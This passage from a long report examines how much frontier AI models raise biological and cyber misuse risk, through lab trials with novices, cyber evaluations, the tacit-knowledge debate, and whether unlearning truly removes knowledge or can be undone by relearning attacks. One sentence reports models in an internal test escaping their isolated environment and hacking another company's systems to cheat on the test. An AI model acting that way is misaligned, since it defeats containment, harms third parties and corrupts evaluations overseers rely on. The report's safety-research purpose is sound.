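The gap in exploitation may not last. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every cyber test in the document. In the same month, Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, which beat the company's flagship on a coding test. Constantin's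 *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (2026) reports that the company gave Sonnet 5.5 the stricter cyber safeguards it had until then kept for its strongest models.

Anthropic also experimented with selectively reducing Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, according to its April announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model is about as strong in cyber as Opus 4.6 but more capable overall. This hints that cyber skill can be separated from general capability to some degree. But the two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the intervention contributed.

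Some of the skill needed to find software vulnerabilities is already too widespread to withhold. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked open-source program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had apparently already found most of curl's other flaws. The jump in recorded vulnerabilities may therefore be due as much to spending as to the model's skill, since Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the search.

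The ability to build exploits was less widespread. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about building exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expected models at that level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026. They also expected building exploits to require dramatically less specialist expertise. If they are right, withholding this skill gives defenders some time to patch, but probably less than a year.

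An attacker with such a model needs little more than computing power and a connection to the target. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS says the models climbed much of the ladder autonomously. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to the AI Security Institute.

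The skill of finding software vulnerabilities can't be patched, but defenders can use it too. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Anthropic tries to favour defenders by letting ordinary users of Opus 5 search for flaws in source code, the code programmers write, while blocking such searches in compiled programs, which attackers more often target. This rule filters requests by their likely purpose but doesn't remove the skill from the model.

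### The domains side by side

In this table, M marks an entry supported by a measurement or a count, and J one that rests on expert judgement.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber: one flaw | Cyber: the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the written part? | Genomes, such as phiX174 at 10,772 bits (M), and much longer papers and methods (J) | Structures of about a line each, and longer methods for making them (J) | A place in the code and what is wrong there, perhaps a few hundred bits (J) | No separate text, because it overlaps with ordinary programming (J) |
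| Is it public, or already in models? | Largely: Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221 (M) | Largely, though public tests are few (J) | Not until someone finds it, after which the patch can give it away (J) | Yes: Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of targets (M) |
| What else does an attacker need? | Materials, a laboratory and practical skill: 16 of nearly 300 synthesised genomes worked (M) | Ingredients, equipment and practical skill (J) | An unpatched target and an exploit, which Mythos Preview built for 21 of 41 flaws (M) | Computing power and network access: Opus 5 completed 8 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack (M) |
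| Can defenders cancel it? | Slowly, with vaccines and treatments (J) | Only partly, with controls on ingredients, detection and protection (J) | Yes, wherever owners install the patch (J) | No, though they can use the same skill to find and fix flaws first (J) |

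## How much can a written answer do without practical skill?

A genome or a chemical structure takes little space to write down, but making the real thing requires laboratory skills that people mostly learn by practice. Some scholars conclude that even a perfect written answer would leave a beginner far from a weapon. If they are right, keeping dangerous text out of AI models protects less than it seems to, because lack of the text was never the main obstacle. The argument is decades older than language models, and researchers have recently begun to test it by studying people doing laboratory work.

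### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he pointed out that people know more than they can put into words. For example, someone can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed weapons designers and argued that design depends on judgement, which newcomers acquire by working alongside experienced colleagues. They also pointed out that Soviet scientists had details of the American bomb from spies, and British scientists had helped to build it, yet both countries took longer to test their own than the Americans had taken to invent theirs. MacKenzie and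 Spinardi concluded that if every designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would partly have to reinvent nuclear weapons.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, and found that they had achieved less with their money, staff and documents than outsiders assumed. Much of the know-how belonged to teams rather than individuals, and secrecy and rigid management kept people from sharing it.

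The usual example outside government is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group whose members included trained scientists. It killed 13 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempted biological attacks apparently killed nobody.

These histories can't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, though. A country that takes five years to build a bomb may have spent most of that time producing the nuclear material. Aum's members may have lacked skill, but analysts have also blamed unsuitable starting material and poor organisation. The failed programmes lacked several things at once, and there is no comparable programme that lacked only the skill.

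### The case that basic skill is quick to learn

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience among its scientists. Their complaint is that people use "tacit knowledge" for very different things. It can mean muscle memory, judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, or practices that a group develops together. For assessing risk, they care more about which skills a dangerous project really needs, and how long a beginner would take to learn them. They estimate the times as follows:

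| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to other equipment, organisms or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement, listed near the bottom of the table, is a real barrier. Developing it often takes years of practice and access to mentors. But they maintain that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills, so a lack of judgement wouldn't stop everyone. Their case depends on this claim, which outsiders can hardly check because the evidence would describe the path.

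Jia and colleagues have public evidence that many people learn basic laboratory skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems. This shows that laboratory work doesn't require rare talent. It is weaker evidence about someone working alone, since students normally have teachers, and Jia and colleagues estimate that supervision cuts the time needed to learn manual techniques from weeks to days.

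### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on what beginners can do alone comes from the 153-participant trial that CSIS cited. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran it in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

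All the participants first received four hours of training in how to use AI models. Then 77 of them were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff told them what to produce but not how, and they had to pick their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

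The five tasks imitated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. Three of them were "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
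| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% (4 of 77 people) | 7% (5 of 76 people) |

The main result surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were closer, at 8% and 16%, but still expected models to double the success rate.

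Forecasters became slightly less worried after learning the result. They had estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected better models to change little. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026.

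But only nine people finished in total, so the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit models that cut success by three quarters about as well as models that more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them. At the success rates they found, a true rise from 6.6% to about 12% would have had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result, and a rise to about 17% would have had a 73% chance. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect, but it could have missed a moderate one.

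The results for individual tasks are more informative, and they suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But excluding people who dropped out can bias a comparison, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

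Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people in the model group than in the other group had reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group that only started more tasks would lead at most steps. They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that AI help multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

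The results count against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Biologists traditionally teach cell culture in person because it involves sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet-only group learned it without a teacher. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that video can convey some skills that are hard to describe in writing.

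Five people with almost no laboratory experience completed all the core tasks in about 156 hours without AI. Success was concentrated in a few people. In the internet-only group, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. If those successes had been unrelated, about two people would have managed both, but at least five did. The ability of the most capable beginners may matter more for security than that of the average beginner.

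Still, none of the five had shown that they could make a dangerous virus on their own. Active Site used a virus that is simpler to build than influenza. Participants did some of the tasks in simplified form and never had to combine the tasks into one project. They had free use of a laboratory and its supplies, while controls on materials might stop a real attacker earlier. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help, which the trial's rules forbade.

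### Bad hands or bad advice

The group with models did worse at only one task, DNA assembly, and a closer look at that task changed the explanation for the whole result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, in which the team read participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

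Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock and a suitable method for joining them. They could make both choices at a computer. Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded. It therefore looked as if 44 people had known what to do but lacked the practical skill to do it.

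But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, and the right ones were only some of them. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out what each person had actually tried to join in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right pieces, and four of those had used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked:

| People with access to models | Original coding | Reanalysis |
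|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a choice of materials coded as correct | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | Not assessed | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Failed despite an apparently correct choice | 44 | 17 |

So 27 failures that had looked like clumsiness were failures of planning, and better manual skill would not have prevented them. Among people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% under the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because people with a wrong plan might also have made mistakes at the bench if their plan had been right.

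The missing information was very short. Participants had to make two products, each from a particular pair out of 17 pieces. There are 136 possible pairs, so naming both correct pairs takes about 14 bits (2 × log₂ 136 ≈ 14.2), less than the six-digit safe code. Yet nearly half of the people who asked for materials ended the trial without this information. They had the internet and the best models of the time, but they had to work out the answer, and the models often gave them a wrong one.

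If a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the group, compared with the 18% who succeeded using only the internet. This estimate is generous, since the people who found a workable plan were probably more careful than the rest. But it shows that better advice could have clearly helped in this task without any improvement in manual skill.

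Seventeen people failed despite having a workable plan, so practical skill still mattered. A wrong plan doesn't always mean that a model was at fault, because participants could ignore good advice or ask questions too vague for any adviser to answer well. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did, and no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on tests of the models' advice, and nobody yet knows how well beginners would do with that advice. The 7% forecast for a repeat in 2026 predates this reanalysis, and may be too low if bad advice mattered as much as it now appears.

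### Trials without a laboratory

If models give useful information but people lack the manual skill to use it, models should help more with tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that they did. Their team from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, each did coding tasks under one of those two conditions.

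After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. If p is the proportion of correct answers, then

odds = p / (1 − p)

and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which correspond to an accuracy of about 18%. So accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The difference grows when success is common. Going from 50% to 80% gives an odds ratio of 4, although the success rate has risen by a factor of only 1.6.

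The benefit is still large, and it is much clearer than in Active Site's trial. On a virology troubleshooting test, beginners scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without. On a test about handling human pathogens, they scored 0.413 with models and 0.104 without. Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. But the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas beginners could spend an hour and a half on the comparable tests. The comparison shows that a beginner with a model and plenty of time can match a hurried expert without one, but it doesn't show that they have equal expertise.

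The size of the effect is also uncertain for other reasons. Ten people produced most of the answers, and some participants had tested language models before. Zhang and colleagues could not hide from participants whether they had access to AI, and those who expected to do better with it may have tried harder.

Beginners using the models often did worse than the models alone, even on some tasks that required no practical skill. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the models alone scored 0.492, while beginners using them scored 0.253. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. Someone who doesn't know a subject can easily reject a right answer or choose the wrong one when two answers disagree.

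Models gave participants an advantage on every set of problems except a long virology exercise, where those without models scored 0.582 and those with models 0.534, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper behind the task. They suspect that this removed most of the models' benefit, since participants no longer had to find the relevant literature. If so, a single document provided much of the help that a model would otherwise have given. The evidence is thin, because the exercise involved few people, some models refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it fits what O'Brien and colleagues saw when they gave their filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper.

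Studies of written plans suggest that models are becoming more useful over time. In 2024, RAND researchers found no significant difference between attack plans people made with the models then available and those they made with the internet alone. That year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

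A later trial, which Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, did find a significant difference. The 33 participants had PhD-level training in biology and only had to write a plan. Those with AI models scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. These studies are hard to compare because they used different tasks and graders. Experts may also have gained more than beginners would, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

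### A small trial, and the newer models

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task of about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. According to Los Alamos, OpenAI provided the models.

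On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to it about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, Romero-Severson and colleagues give totals of four with the model and three without, but they describe only two successes in the group without it, one on each attempt. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what anyone could have done alone.

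The observations are more useful than the counts because they show that some problems came from the model's instructions rather than the participants' manual skill. In early sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could respond by voice and video, thinking that beginners would find this easier than text. Participants found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

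No public laboratory trial appears to have tested beginners using models from 2026. Developers have run newer tests of the models alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow its GPT-6.2 Astra model could carry out by itself, using three harmless stand-in organisms. Such a test can show whether a model makes good decisions from one step to the next, but not whether a beginner would contaminate the sample. A simulation may also leave out the difficulties of real laboratory work.

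### What a null result can mean

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. Active Site measured how often a group of beginners succeeded with help from particular models. If they did no better than the internet-only group, the cause could be missing skill, bad advice, poor use of good advice, or too few participants to detect a real benefit. The main result therefore doesn't establish that the knowledge wasn't compact, even though people had access to the written answers and still failed.

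There is evidence for all four. The 17 people who had a workable plan but failed at DNA assembly probably lacked some practical skill. Another 31 had the wrong pieces or the wrong method, which points to bad advice or poor use of advice. The trial also had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a near-doubling of the success rate.

Poor use is the hardest to assess. In a commentary from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors points out that such a trial measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participant's skill in using it. Many people may learn to use models slowly, and other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Forty percent of participants with models never uploaded an image, although photographs could have helped a model to diagnose problems. But people who used the models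 more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone doesn't seem to be enough, though more skilful use might help.

This leaves open whether the knowledge is compact. To show that it isn't, researchers would have to give people a short, correct message and see them fail. In Active Site's trial, many participants never received such a message. The result is therefore better evidence of how well mid-2025 models worked as advisers than of how much information a beginner needs.

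A positive result wouldn't have proved that the knowledge is compact either. Participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, or more than 800 over the trial. If that help had made them succeed, it would have been closer to eight weeks of tutoring than to a short secret. Their success would have shown that text can convey much of what people call tacit knowledge, but perhaps only as ordinary laboratory advice that is too plentiful for a developer to filter out.

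The gap also shrinks with practice. If Jia and colleagues are right about how quickly people learn the basics, what someone still lacks after a few months in a laboratory may be mostly choices like the 14 bits in the DNA task, plus whatever expert judgement the project requires. Models can supply the choices if their advice is right, but it is less clear whether they can supply the judgement. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experienced biologists, who would need the least additional information.

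A better trial could separate these explanations. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next and researchers can see where each person gets stuck. Adding a third group that receives short written instructions checked by experts would also help. If this group did much better than the group with models, the main obstacle would be bad advice from the models or poor use of it. If it still failed, beginners would need something the instructions left out, most likely practical skill. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, and giving participants another model would have been straightforward. The third group would require more participants, but the harmless tasks and the methods for assessing them already exist.

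## Does unlearning remove knowledge from a trained model?

If a model can give a beginner the few bits of advice they lack, an obvious remedy is to remove that advice from the model. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP brought scores on the proxy biology questions close to chance. This suggests the knowledge was removed, but a model can score at chance while its parameters still hold the answers. Further training may then bring the knowledge back, which researchers call relearning. Relearning matters most for open-weight models.

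### Pushing the model off course

An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set represents the subject the developer wants to remove, called the forget domain, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep. The simplest approach reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting that text, while training normally on the retain set.

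Li and colleagues' method, now known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the inside of the model instead. As a model reads, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, and later layers use them to predict the next word. RMU trains the model so that forget text produces meaningless activations at one chosen layer, while retain text produces the same activations as before. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the objective in one line, which in slightly simpler notation is

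L = ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + β × ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here x_F is a passage from the forget set and x_R is one from the retain set. The model being trained has activations h, and a frozen copy of the original model has activations h₀. The random direction u has length 1, c sets how far along u the activations should go, and β sets the weight of the retain set. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. Training minimizes L.

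Suppose a layer had two activations instead of thousands. With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target is (6, 8). If a forget passage produces (1, −4), the first term is 5² + 12² = 169. Training might move those activations to (5, 7), which cuts the term to 2. If the same change shifts one activation on a retain passage by 1, and β is 10, the second term adds 10. The total is then 12, far below 169, so the method allows a little damage to other subjects.

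An early version, called CUT, chose its direction by comparing the model's activations for "You are a novice" at some subject with those for "You are an expert", then pushed the model's activations towards the novice ones. The later version uses a random direction, so it scrambles the model's response to the subject rather than making the model imitate a novice.

Li and colleagues had two reasons to think the knowledge was gone. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers out of the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. It succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. But the search covered only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and neither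 test involved changing the model's parameters, which anyone can do with an open-weight model.

### Giving back some of the facts

Retraining an unlearned model on the facts it lost doesn't show whether unlearning removed them, because the model may just learn them again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divided a set of facts into five parts and applied unlearning to all of them. They then trained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth.

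The test depends on the facts being independent. Learning the dates of some events doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so training the model on four parts can't teach it the fifth. If the model can then answer questions about the fifth part, the answers must already have been in its parameters, and the training only undid whatever was hiding them.

Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the parameters of the original model and U(θ) the parameters after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if

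I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. At zero, somebody could examine every parameter by any method and still do no better than a coin toss. No experiment can try every method, so the retraining test can show that information remains but can't prove that it has gone.

The researchers tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The facts to be unlearned were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from a broad knowledge test, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The researchers divided each set into five parts of 157 questions. Unlearning generally lowered the scores, but retraining on four of the parts recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on the fifth, when unlearning had lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than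 5%. Even when RMU was so aggressive that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the dates.

The 88% recovery rate can overstate how much knowledge returned, because it is a ratio of two scores that both include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% on a four-option test, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, which would count as a recovery rate of 38%. With those 25 points subtracted from both scores, the recovery rate would still be about 80%.

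Two checks support Deeb and Roger's interpretation. In the first, they made up random birthdays for invented people, split them into five parts, and trained a model on four. The model had never seen any of the birthdays before, and it scored at most 31.2% on the fifth part, so the training taught it almost nothing about the other birthdays. In the second check, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information had to still be in the first half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

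The main objection is that facts may be less independent than they look. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that training on questions about some of the invented people in TOFU, a popular unlearning test, improved accuracy on questions about the others. The questions must have shared patterns that a model could exploit. WMDP's biology questions also have such a pattern, since choosing the longest answer beats blind guessing. But choosing the longest answer doesn't help when every option is a year, and the dates were recovered too.

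The test can also miss hidden knowledge, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, reteaching the model some facts might not expose the rest. And it only works for knowledge that comes in separate pieces. Deeb and Roger point out that the ability to write code is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about each other, so the test is of little use for the broad skill behind much of the cyber risk.

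When a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning instead of pretraining, two of the three unlearning methods worked well, with recovery rates below 35%. Dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so tests that use invented facts recently taught to a model probably make unlearning look more effective than it is.

### Damage that is easy to repair

After unlearning, training a model on some facts can bring back others. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute this to unlearning methods that disrupt general concepts instead of the specific facts they target. For example, a method can make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by disrupting its concept of "capital" without removing the fact. They estimate that unlearning the French capital disrupts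 the Spanish one 84% as strongly. Training on any text that uses the same general concepts then repairs them, which makes the specific facts available again.

Their evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. For each run, they noted the model's WMDP score when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Retraining restored the score to about that level at most, so forgetting before that point lasted, while later forgetting was usually reversible. The 0.1% threshold is a rule of thumb they found by trial and error, but it suggests that even slight damage to other knowledge is a warning sign that further forgetting may not last.

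Their own method, CIR, first identifies the patterns in a model's activations that are common to many texts, then removes them from the calculation so that unlearning changes only what is specific to each fact. After retraining, accuracy on biology and cyber questions was reduced more than 30 times as much by CIR as by the best older method they tried, partly because the older method had almost no lasting effect. CIR took less than three seconds of processor time per fact.

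Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, developed this idea further. They broke activations down into directions and ranked them by how much they vary across the forget set. The top few account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes these top directions, and retraining quickly changes them back. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that retraining undoes is roughly

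1 − exp(−k × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variation along a direction, T is the amount of retraining and k is a constant. Take a direction with a hundredth of the variation of the main one. By the time retraining has undone 95% of the change along the main direction, it has undone only 3% along the other.

Xiao and colleagues therefore made unlearning ignore the top directions. They combined this with CIR and ran Deeb and Roger's test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

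| Accuracy (%) | Original | RMU | RMU, after retraining | Combined method | Combined method, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cyber | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

After the combined method, the model scored close to chance on biology and only a few points above chance on the other two. Its general knowledge score fell only slightly, from 65.1% to about 64%, while RMU lowered it to between 45.5% and 56.8%. RMU did much less damage in the different model that Li and colleagues tested, so a better-tuned RMU might have done better in this comparison.

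These results also help answer the objection about shared patterns. If retraining on four fifths of the biology facts taught a model how to guess the rest, the score should have risen substantially here too, but it rose by less than four points.

This is the best evidence so far that unlearning can do more than hide facts, but it is too early to rely on it. The models had at most 9 billion parameters and the forget sets were small. Xiao and colleagues built their method to resist this kind of retraining, and didn't test whether clever prompts could extract the facts. Its success on biology also depended on one setting, and with the worst choice accuracy returned to 36.7%. Earlier defences have failed against stronger attacks. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which was designed to resist further training, and recovered as much knowledge as they got from the original model once they searched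 more widely for a training set-up that worked.

Other papers from 2026 report mixed results. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that moving a model's parameters far from where they started doesn't make it safe, since a random or destructive change can move them just as far. It finds that tamper resistance is better predicted by whether the change is concentrated in the parameters that matter for the forget domain. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), three passes through the relearning data raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26% to 51% after a standard unlearning method, but left it at 26% after a new one. The relearning data came from the forget set itself, so the result shows tamper resistance but is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared several methods from the same starting WMDP accuracy of about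 40%, and accuracy recovered for all of them under enough relearning pressure. The paper describes its own method's advantage as "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

### Starting again with a fresh model

A more drastic approach is to keep the unlearned model's behaviour and throw away its parameters. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that led to this approach, which showed how little a model's answers reveal about what it has stored. The researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages. The two ended up behaving almost identically, so the bilingual model's output suggested that it had unlearned Korean.

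Then they trained both models on Korean, and the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random parameters and been trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must have come from what the bilingual model's parameters still contained.

Distillation trains a new model to reproduce another's output, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then distilled the result into a new one. The new model gained the abilities that the unlearned model still showed, but not the ones that unlearning had only suppressed. One experiment targeted Korean, and another targeted multiplication and division. In both, the new model relearned the targeted material much more slowly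 than the unlearned model did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

The drawback is the cost of training a whole new model. Lee and colleagues reduced this by starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to replace. (This β has nothing to do with the one in RMU.) With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the new model starts from scratch. More damage makes relearning slower, but repairing the model then takes more computing. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing. Developers would also need to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering means checking all of it.

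That saves training for a developer who already has a model and wants to fix it. A developer who has yet to train one would have to do the original training and then another 60–80% as much, so filtering the data first seems more efficient if they can find the dangerous text. The method makes most sense for developers who were going to distil their model anyway, since unlearning beforehand adds little work.

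The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues used the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model. Distillation slowed relearning but lowered the model's general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used in the original training. This is plausible, but the clear successes so far are with small models and artificial tasks.

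### Why relearning is fast

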